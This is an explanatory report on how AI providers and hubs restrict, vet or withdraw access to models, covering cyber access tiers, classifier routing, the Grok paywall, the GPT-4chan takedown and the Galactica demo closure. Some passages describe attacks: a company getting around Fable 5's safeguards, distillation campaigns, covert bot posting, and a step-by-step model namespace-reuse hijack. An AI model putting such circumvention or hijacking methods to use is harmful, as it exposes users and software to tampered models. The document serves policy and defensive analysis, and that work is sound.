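A provider can reduce the damage from a ban by announcing when it will end and exempting customers it already knows well. It can also match the banned group closely to the danger. If the attackers all signed up last week, for example, banning new accounts is better than banning a whole country. But attackers can get around a narrow rule more easily once they work out what it is.

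#### Discrimination

Bans by nationality or country treat people as suspects because of where they come from. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so banning those institutions would mainly have stopped harmless work. It would also have stopped work that a scientist in a supported country could continue.

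Anthropic replies that its rules concern where people are and who controls their employers. A government can pressure a company without giving its staff any choice. That argument supports a rule on ownership much better than one on nationality, since a Chinese citizen working for a hospital in London isn't under a Chinese employer's control.

In practice, the two can be hard to separate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports on the updated rules, which took effect on 12 November. Some users said they lost their accounts after an identity check with a Chinese passport, while others with Chinese passports kept theirs. One had passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November. These reports come from the users themselves, and the closures may have had other causes, such as signs that the person was in China.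 Anthropic had published no totals by then, so outsiders could not tell whether passports made a difference.

#### Lost visibility

Banning customers, like suspending fine-tuning, leaves the provider unable to monitor the people who leave. Anthropic argues that AI companies see threats that even governments can't. One of the researchers redesigning toxins used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports, which gave Anthropic a view of work in a national research programme. State-backed users also have other models available. OpenAI notes that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models running on local machines.

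Seeing what customers are doing is only useful if somebody acts on it, though, and the customers benefit from every answer they get in the meantime. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the whole process. It saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges in the campaign.

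## Restricting a model to vetted or paying users

A provider can ban a harmful customer only after finding them. An access tier instead requires every customer to show that they qualify before they can use the model or its riskier functions. A banned user who returns under another name then gets only the access that any new customer gets.

In the water-plant incident, the developer might have kept the new model running for water companies and security teams, who could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, and moved everyone else to the previous version. To do this, the developer would have needed to know by Wednesday night which accounts belonged to those companies and teams.

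### How a tier is built

Anthropic's filters stop ordinary users from getting help with many security tasks, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). People who do security work can apply to have those filters relaxed through the company's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since 6 October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
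|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | 75 | 2 weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a passport, driving licence or similar document and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. A security-testing firm applying for Red Team Access must also prove that it does such testing, for instance with an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm with neither can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates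 and a redacted example of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

Defense Access also requires customers to protect their accounts by replacing their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. Most customers must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. The tiers relax only the cybersecurity filters, so a tester cleared to attack power-grid software gets no extra help with biology.

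Anthropic reserves the right to reduce or withdraw a customer's access whenever it sees a breach of its policies, and it alone decides when to do so. If a company using the API exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 people, all its workspaces automatically lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. A company that adds a few helpers during an attack could therefore lose the extra access for its whole team.

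### OpenAI's two checks

OpenAI separates the question of who a customer is from the question of what the customer wants to do.

Singh (2025) reported that OpenAI would give organisations access to some advanced models if they verified themselves with a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it hard to open accounts in bulk. If each Claude account had needed its own check under a similar rule, the operators linked to Alibaba would have had to find almost 25,000 identity documents.

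OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for security work, which is now called Daybreak. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can help make other people's systems safer. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and is open to organisations and adult individuals. Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply. A purchase does not guarantee access to either.

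Blue and Red differ more than their descriptions suggest. A separate filter can block a request, or the model itself can refuse because its developer trained it to. Blue removes the filters but leaves the trained refusals, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). When OpenAI tested requests for advanced attack techniques, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with the filters on and 2.0 per cent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only under Red, completed 95.0 per cent. An emergency involving this kind of request would therefore call for closing Red first, since closing Blue would hinder defenders considerably and stop very little.

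Permission also depends on the model. Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, but customers need Red to relax them on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Approved customers have to switch the relaxed safeguards on, so their ordinary work normally stays under the standard safeguards.

The contract attached to OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of the application form, makes the customer responsible for everything done with its approved accounts and keys. The customer must report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can take any action it thinks necessary for safety, including suspension without a refund. This wording is broader than Anthropic's and fits an emergency better, because a provider may need to withdraw a defective model from customers who have broken no rule.

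### Restricting a model before its release

If a provider restricts a model before general release, nobody loses access. The provider can add users as it vets them, and no hospital or business depends on the model yet.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it judged the model too good at hacking to sell openly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find flaws in important software. By then Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic added 150 organisations on 2 June, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

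Outsiders could not easily judge whether the danger justified the restriction. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who suspected hype and complained that people could not evaluate the model for themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute did get to test it, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

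Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that Mythos Preview showed a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. It also cited the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. If the seven-month figure is right, the restriction could give defenders a worthwhile head start of roughly that length to repair their software before other models catch up.

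Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted.

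This arrangement restricts requests for most people and vets only those who need the dangerous capabilities, so ordinary use requires no identity check. Its disadvantage is that it depends entirely on the classifiers. When Anthropic announced the 150 extra organisations, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Only a week later it considered its new safeguards ready, although government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Three days after the launch, Amazon's finding that it could get around them led to the US order against both models.

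### Narrowing access people already have

Restricting a model is much harder after release, as the June order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic could not vet that many users overnight, so it cut off access for all of them.

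The closure was fast. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. US Eastern time, and one API account lost access to Fable 5 about 4 hours and 38 minutes later. The software developer Simon Willison had a script sending the model a greeting about once a minute, and the log in Willison (2026) shows the last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59. Other accounts may have lost access earlier or later. The error message included advice to use Opus 4.8, so the owners of software that depended on Fable 5 knew what to try when it failed.

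Mythos 5's users lost access even though they had been vetted. GovConWire relays a report that parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, were among them. According to Techzine, some organisations in Project Glasswing could still use the older Mythos Preview.

Vetting did help with the reopening. In a letter quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), the US commerce secretary allowed Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" five days before Fable 5 returned. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because a small group of known organisations would be using it. A provider that keeps a list of vetted customers can likewise reopen first to those it knows best.

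The current tiers would probably not solve the problem that caused the total shutdown. The American law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Anthropic's programme accepts a driving licence, which usually doesn't prove nationality. For an organisation, it checks the business and the person applying, so Anthropic would still not know the nationality of everyone on a 75-person team.

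The order also pushed a competitor towards restricting a model before release. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the US government had approved.

### Grok and the paywall

In January 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted access by requiring payment instead of vetting users. People had been asking Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X, to undress women and children in photographs. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers had found Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent.

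Regulators were already involved. Dawn's *Grok to offer image generation only to paid subscribers after backlash* reports that on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The British prime minister wanted "all options to be on the table". According to Holyrood, Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, said it had made urgent contact with X and xAI.

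On 9 January, Grok began telling X users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The restriction covered much less than the message implied:

- People who asked Grok for an image by replying to it publicly on X now had to subscribe.
- Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* found that people without a subscription could still edit pictures through X's desktop site, or by long-pressing an image in its app.
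- The separate Grok app still made images for free, as RNZ (2026) reported, and so did Grok's own website.

The number of explicit deepfakes fell markedly after the change, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). The fall is some evidence that the paywall worked, but it probably overstates the effect. xAI closed the public route, and images made by the other routes did not appear in the public feed, so some of the abuse may have moved to those routes without being counted.

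#### Payment as a test of safety

Requiring payment reduces the number of users and gives the provider a name and card number for each remaining user, but it doesn't reveal what they want to use the model for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people use an image tool and 10,000 of them abuse it. When the provider starts charging, 5 per cent of the ordinary users subscribe, as do 10 per cent of the abusers, who want the tool more. This leaves 49,500 ordinary users and 1,000 abusers. Abuse has fallen by 90 per cent, but the share of users who are abusers has doubled to about 2 per cent. If half of the 9,000 abusers who didn't pay then find a free way to continue, abuse falls by only 45 per cent.

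The stronger argument for a paywall is that subscribers can be identified. This may deter people who would be ashamed or prosecuted if caught, provided the company looks for abuse and acts on it. A paywall offers little protection against people with stolen cards, and it does not help a woman whose picture a subscriber has already altered. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* reports critics' main objection, that the tool could still make the harmful images.

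An access tier was also the wrong kind of measure for this harm. Whether writing an exploit is good or bad depends on who writes it and whose system it targets, so it makes sense to ask for credentials. But no credential entitles anyone to sexual images of a child or of an adult who hasn't consented, so the provider should block that function for everyone, including paying users. Anthropic also requires a paid plan for its security tiers, but only as a starting point for its other checks.

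### The costs of vetting

Vetting makes customers much more accountable to a provider than payment does. The provider knows the organisation, the purpose and often the team, and can usually inspect the records, while the customer risks losing its contract. That accountability is worth some inconvenience for tools as dangerous as Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6-Cyber, though much of the burden falls on people who would have used the tools well.

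#### Unequal access

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. The first Glasswing partners were mostly very large companies, while a small water company may have no one on staff who could apply. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but applicants can do little about most of them.

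A provider can share some of a model's benefits without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on a client's behalf, as long as the client gets only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a scanning product that runs on Mythos 5 and gives business customers a list of flaws in their own code, with suggested repairs. A small company can get its flaws repaired this way without holding an account that a thief could use to attack others. Anthropic also offers $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

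#### Independent researchers

Vetting can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes an independent researcher whom Claude's filters blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But an applicant can also be rejected over a trivial mistake. On OpenAI's forum, ryanlldridge reported sending a screen capture of an identity document instead of the photograph OpenAI wanted. OpenAI rejected it, and the settings page then showed that verification was no longer available to the organisation. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, which is fairer and probably no less safe.

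A larger problem is that individuals can't apply for the higher tiers at either company. Researchers working alone find many serious flaws and sometimes have to write an exploit to convince a software company that a flaw matters. OpenAI has made a few exceptions, but it might be better for an established security organisation to vouch for individuals and supervise their work.

Organisations may also need help within hours, as Hugging Face's responders did when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on their systems. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access applications, though fast, is slow for an emergency, so likely defenders should apply in advance. Providers could also keep a few reviewers on call for those who haven't.

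#### Misuse of a vetted account

A vetted employee may turn malicious, or a criminal may steal the employee's key. Either is worse than misuse of an ordinary account because the safeguards are weaker. Based on OpenAI's test, a thief with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber would get about 95 of every 100 advanced attack requests completed, compared with one or two on an ordinary account. OpenAI's contract seems to make the customer pay for resulting third-party claims, without the usual limit on liability. That gives customers a strong reason to guard their keys but doesn't stop an attack in progress.

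Technical limits help more in the first hours. In an earlier case, an attacker used a stolen Claude key for about three weeks. A key that expired after seven days would have cut that to a week at most, unless the thief could also get its replacement. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to confirm logins with a small physical device called a hardware security key. For GPT-6 Cyber, which requires approval beyond Red, OpenAI accepts API requests only from an approved list of internet addresses, so a stolen key alone does not work from any other address.

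## Taking a model down from a hub: GPT-4chan

Expiring keys and lists of approved addresses work because the provider runs the model. A hub lets users download the model's files, so those controls don't work there. Hugging Face faced this problem publicly in June 2022, when it was hosting GPT-4chan, a model that imitated a forum known for hateful posts.

### From upload to block

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. He trained it on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message forum, using its "politically incorrect" board, where racist and antisemitic posts are common. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, puts the training data at 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Other people had already published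 the base model and the data.

Kilcher then used the model to run ten bots on the same board, without telling its users. The bots made about 30,000 posts over two days, roughly a tenth of all posts on the board. Some users suspected a government agent. Empty posts eventually revealed the bots. The model imitated people who post a picture without text, but the bots couldn't attach pictures.

On 3 June, Kilcher published a video about the experiment and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could try it in their browsers. Posting as ykilcher42 in the Reddit thread *This is the worst AI ever*, he also linked to the training data, the code for running the model and a separate website for trying it. He did not release the code for the bots.

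Kilcher contacted Hugging Face about the model before releasing it, according to Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee quoted in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The site had no gating feature yet, and Tunstall thought in hindsight that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. Within hours of the video, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, asked on Twitter whether Hugging Face's staff knew what they were hosting.

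| Date in 2022 | Time since upload | What happened | Downloads so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | None | Kilcher uploads the model; Oakden-Rayner raises the alarm | Not reported |
| 6 June | 3 days | Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, explains why the model is still up | More than 1,000 |
| 7 June | 4 days | Hugging Face gates the model | 1,400 to 1,500 |
| Probably by 10 June | About a week at most | Hugging Face blocks all downloads | 1,400 to 1,500 |

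The discussion on the model's page began when KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, asked Kilcher why he had thought it was a good idea to let the model post unfiltered. Several commenters urged Hugging Face to disable the files immediately and restore access once the gate was ready, since people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. The company left the files up while its engineers finished the gate. Delangue wrote on 7 June that they had "rushed a first version" that morning.

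The gate lasted a few days at most. Delangue told Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) that the company had then blocked every download. The exact date is unclear, but Mellor reported on 10 June that Delangue had "pulled the plug". The page stayed online, with a notice that Hugging Face had disabled access.

By then, a user called Aspie96 had put the model on the Internet Archive, a free digital library, and its smaller files on GitHub. Aspie96 posted both addresses in KCramer's discussion, so people could now find the copies through Hugging Face's own page. On Reddit, the same user pointed out that Hugging Face had started requiring registration and might add more restrictions. Gating the model may therefore have encouraged people to copy it, by making them think it would soon disappear.

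Copies of the model remained available. In October 2024, text-generation-webui, a program that runs models on home computers, still had an instruction page, *GPT-4chan*, that directed users to other downloads. By early 2025, Hugging Face itself was hosting a possible substitute, v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B*, a newer model trained on 4chan posts.

The block removed the easiest way to get the model. It did not affect Kilcher's separate website, although Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reports that this later went offline too. No takedown could have prevented the 30,000 posts, because Kilcher's bots had made them before the upload. A takedown could only have kept other people from doing something similar, and the first three days mattered most for that because most of the recorded downloads happened then.

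### Whether Hugging Face should have hosted it

Kilcher told Vice that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". On the model's page, he challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a harm that people could cause with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-J or the older GPT-2, both freely available. He also argued that the model was hard to aim at a particular target, and that other people needed it to reproduce his results.

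Oakden-Rayner's main objection was that anyone could download the model. Medical researchers who want sensitive data often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement, and one well-known database also requires a course in research ethics. Oakden-Rayner wanted similar checks for models that could do harm.

Delangue called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but defended hosting the model. After a long internal debate, Hugging Face had decided to keep hosting it, provided that it carried clear warnings about its problems and couldn't be tried in the browser. The company thought researchers could use the model to learn what training on such data does and to study web material that other models are already trained on.

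Kilcher and Delangue both mentioned GPT-4chan's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where it did slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3. The Gradient gave this result little weight. All three models did worse than random guessing in the multiple-choice part. Fine-tuning may have raised GPT-4chan's score by making it forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. In the written part, an irrelevant answer counts as truthful if it isn't false. The result probably reveals more about the test than about the model, which Kilcher later said had been his point.

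A better research case for GPT-4chan was that it could produce, in bulk, the examples scientists need to build hate-speech detectors. The Gradient notes that other researchers had already trained hate-speech generators for this purpose without releasing a model to the public. Kilcher could have sent the weights to researchers who asked for them, as he offered to do with the records of the bots' conversations.

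On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated an open letter condemning Kilcher's deployment of the bots, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. They accepted that it can be reasonable to train a model on toxic speech to detect or study it, but condemned using the model to post tens of thousands of hateful messages while hiding that a machine had written them. Hugging Face had blocked the model before the letter circulated, so the letter didn't influence the takedown. Liang and Reich took no position in it on whether a hub should host such a model for research.

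Others defended the release more broadly. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) quotes an anonymous user who objected that "a model is a tool". Aspie96 copied the model because they thought people should be allowed to have it.

Kilcher's argument about substitutes has some merit, but GPT-J was not quite as useful to somebody who wanted a hate-speech bot, because they would first have had to fine-tune it. Kilcher's own project took about three months, although that probably included more than the training. Removing the finished model would have left people with little skill or patience having to do the fine-tuning themselves.

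His demand for proof of harm is less convincing. Copies of a model can spread long before anybody documents how people use them, so a hub that waits for proof will act too late. Still, as of that June, nobody had shown that a downloaded copy had hurt anyone, and the model had some research value. The kind of vetting Oakden-Rayner proposed would have suited it better than a complete block, but Hugging Face had no system for it.

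### What a hub can do to a model

Gorwa and Veale found that Hugging Face also had no content policy for a case like this one, though its terms of service let it remove anything it had "a concern" about. It published a policy in August 2022 and added standards for models in June 2023. Staff would now consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current policy to 10 April 2025 and says clear violations are "subject to immediate action". The 2023 version already restricted content that tries to generate code for damaging or breaking into computer systems. That restriction would probably cover a model tuned to attack water plants.

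| Measure | Existing download links | Versions stored on the hub | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Keep working | Stay available | One click dismisses it |
| Gating | Work for users who meet the conditions | Stay available to those users | The conditions may be very easy to meet |
| Disabling the files | Fail | The hub keeps them | The owner can upload the model elsewhere |
| Deleting the model | Fail, unless somebody reuses the name | The hub loses them, unless it saves a copy | Evidence may disappear |
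| Suspending the account | May fail for everything the user hosts | Depends on what the hub does with the files | Software that uses the owner's other models may break |

The warning label is mainly for visitors who want to avoid certain content. Hugging Face shows a pop-up on the page of any model tagged "not-for-all-audiences", and users can turn these pop-ups off in their settings. The policy also allows staff to "unrank" a model, which presumably makes it harder to find. Users can still download a model that has been tagged or unranked.

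Gating can be strict, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that users often need only share their username and email address with the model's author. This won't stop anyone determined, but it gives the author a list of people to contact if the model turns out to be dangerous. Gorwa and Veale add that an agreement users explicitly accept is usually easier to enforce than terms they never see.

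Disabling is the most useful measure in the first hour because staff can reverse it. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Hugging Face employee no-mad told the owners of an app that the company had flagged it after a private report. The owners could still open and edit the app, and no-mad promised to reinstate it once they had removed the offending material or added safeguards. If the problem were dangerous weights, staff would also need to stop the owner from moving or renaming them on the hub.

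Suspending an account affects much more than taking down one model. ConductAtlas warns that users lose access to all the models, datasets and apps they host. This may be justified for somebody who repeatedly uploads malicious models, but it is excessive for a researcher with 50 useful models and one bad one.

Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, which keeps a history of changes. If the owner replaces a dangerous file with a harmless one, the dangerous file normally stays in the history, where anyone can still download it by requesting the earlier version. To take the model down fully, staff need to block the whole history as well as the current version.

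Software that loads a model by name usually saves the files in a cache on the user's computer and reuses them, even if the hub has since removed or restricted the model. After Hugging Face gated GPT-4chan, someone in KCramer's discussion got an error because the software could neither download the files nor find them in the cache. Someone who had run the model the day before could probably have kept using it. Blocking downloads affects cloud servers more easily, because many start with an empty cache and have to download the model again each time.

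#### How Hugging Face uses these powers

A hub's staff may not find everything that breaks its policy. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) describes a test by the research group AI Forensics in which seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nude pictures, including of children. The testers didn't have to get around any safeguard. A model that one hub bans can also reappear on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had moved these models to Hugging Face after a different site banned them.

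The ordinary reporting process may also be wrong for an emergency. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face prefers to let users and authors settle disputes in the open, with staff intervening only when necessary. Its *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion. That is reasonable when two users disagree about a licence, but it could draw attention to a dangerous file before anyone has disabled it. The person who reported the app did so privately, so some private route exists. A hub should make that route prominent and have someone monitor it at night.

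### When somebody else registers a deleted name

Deleting a dangerous model and its author's account can create a new danger, because somebody else may be able to take over the account's name. Software usually requests a model from Hugging Face by its author's account name followed by the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an author deleted an account, anyone could take its name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's name, and software that still requested the old model would download the new one.

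Researchers at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, give an invented example in which an organisation called DentalAI publishes a model that finds tooth decay in images. Dental software around the world starts using it. The organisation later deletes its account. A criminal then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a tampered model under the original model's name. The dental software may then give wrong diagnoses, or the criminal may gain access to the computers running it.

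If DentalAI deletes its account without transferring the model, requests for the model fail until the criminal takes the name, so somebody may notice. If DentalAI transfers the model to another organisation before deleting its account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and they keep working. Once the criminal registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and the software receives the criminal's version without interruption.

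Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned account names, uploaded their own models and gained access to the environments where the services ran them. They then removed the code that had given them access. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names that could be registered again. The researchers were demonstrating the method and do not describe any criminals using it.

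After the researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, the company began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared, and it stops customers from deploying them. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no specific fix at either company. In September 2025, they wrote that the risk still existed.

Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a model instead of just its name. A replacement under the same name wouldn't contain that version, so the request should fail. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy in storage that the user controls. Such a copy helps against impostors but makes an emergency takedown less effective. A company that follows the advice will keep running a dangerous model after the hub disables it, and may not notice the takedown unless someone tells it directly.

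In an emergency, an abandoned name would be especially attractive to criminals, who would learn from the news which model had disappeared while thousands of programs might still be requesting it. Hugging Face avoided this risk with GPT-4chan by disabling the files but leaving the page in place. Almost three years later, Kilcher's Hugging Face profile still listed the model, so nobody else could take its name. The Unit 42 findings concern authors who deleted their own accounts, but a hub that terminates an author's account should also make sure that this doesn't free the name.

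### An order for taking a model down

A takedown can be a mistake, or serve somebody's political interests. In October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let people make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. The company cited the underlying software's licence, which banned political use, although Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would consider such satire legitimate.

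GitHub (2021) tries to limit such mistakes by using the least restrictive measure that solves the problem, usually acting against one project instead of a whole account, and letting users appeal. A hub can follow the same principles in an emergency without being slow, as long as it starts with steps it can reverse:

1. Disable every version of the files, along with any demo or service on the hub that runs the model. One authorised person should be able to do this before anyone debates labels or gates. Staff can test the block from a computer with an empty cache by requesting both the latest version and an older one, first without logging in and then from an ordinary account. Every request should fail.

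2. Lock the model and the account so that the owner can't delete, rename or transfer them. Reserve both names, as well as any older names that redirect to the model.

3. Preserve the evidence. This includes the files, the page, its discussion and change history, the download records and the owner's account details. Staff should also record a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, so that they can later prove which file they removed. Only a few people should have access, and lawyers should check what the hub may keep, because possessing some material is a crime.

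4. Search the hub for the same files under other names. Hashes will find exact copies, but even a small change to a file produces a different hash, so staff also need to check models that name the disabled one as their base. Copies on other sites require a separate search.

5. Contact the companies whose catalogues draw on the hub, such as Google and Microsoft. They may have stored their own copies, so the hub should ask each one to confirm that its customers can no longer deploy the model.

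6. Put a notice on the page with the date and a general reason. It may name a safer version, but it shouldn't redirect software there automatically, because the software's owners need to know that something has changed. Staff should close the discussion or check comments before they appear, so that nobody can use the page to advertise copies.

7. Tell the owner the reasons and how to appeal, and add the case to a public record. Hugging Face keeps a list of takedown requests, but Gorwa and Veale found no request there for one of the Xi Jinping removals, which made it hard for outsiders to judge.

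8. Once the immediate danger has passed, decide whether to restore the model, gate it, keep it disabled or delete the files. If the hub deletes them, it should leave an empty page under the old name and keep that name reserved for as long as any software might still request it.

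## Developers who withdrew their own models: Galactica and WizardLM-2

Meta closed part of its Galactica release in November 2022, and a Microsoft team withdrew WizardLM-2 in April 2024. Both acted within about two days, without an official order, but people could still download both models in the summer of 2026. These withdrawals should have been easier than blocking GPT-4chan, because the developers themselves wanted the models back, whereas Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan against its author's wishes.

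### Galactica

Galactica was a family of language models for scientific work. A small team at Meta AI trained it on papers, textbooks, reference works, chemical formulas and protein sequences, and released it on 15 November 2022 in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. The team intended it to help scientists summarise literature, find citations, solve mathematical problems and annotate molecules. Ross Taylor, who led the research, said in Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to offer Galactica there as a writing assistant.

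Anyone could type a request into a public demo on the web. Anyone with suitable hardware could also download the code and weights.

Scientists who tried the demo soon found that it produced convincing nonsense. According to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*, the demo credited real authors with papers that did not exist and linked to nonexistent code repositories. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes" because readers would struggle to tell its output from real science. The demo also returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter.

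Meta closed the demo early on 17 November, about two days after the launch, though press accounts often say three. It called this a pause and said the models were still available to researchers. On 18 November, a Hugging Face employee switched off the tool for trying the largest version in a browser, without giving a reason, but left the weights in place (Hugging Face, 2022). The Galactica team kept updating its code until March 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Model API for GALACTICA*. In July 2026, Hugging Face's page for the largest version, *GALACTICA 120 B*, still showed 701 downloads in a month.

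#### Meta's explanation and its critics

Meta's first public reaction was an irritable tweet from its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who said people could no longer have fun by misusing the demo and asked whether they were happy. A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company had closed the demo so that it would not mislead people. She described Galactica as a research project with a "low-key release", which users had judged as a product. But MIT Technology Review described a demo that Meta "had encouraged everyone to try out", in a passage quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), a post on a statistics blog.

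Taylor was franker in comments quoted by Willison (2023), admitting that an overstretched team of eight had released a "demo of a base model without checks". A base model has not yet had the further training that teaches it to follow instructions. The team had relied on four disclaimers about false output and had hoped to learn what scientists would ask. Taylor told Lambert that the team also wanted to be first and took more risk than it should have. For the demo, the team raised the model's temperature, which makes output more varied. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate.

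Taylor also hinted that the demo closed for reasons that would astonish people, but he might not be free to discuss them, so Meta's public explanation may be incomplete.

LeCun argued that the misuse of language models people had feared for years had mostly not happened. Lambert, who studies language models, thinks the backlash was overblown. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng supported the research but wished Meta had assessed the harms more thoroughly before opening the demo.

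Closing the Galactica demo probably did little to keep plausible false science away from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced false information and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

### WizardLM-2

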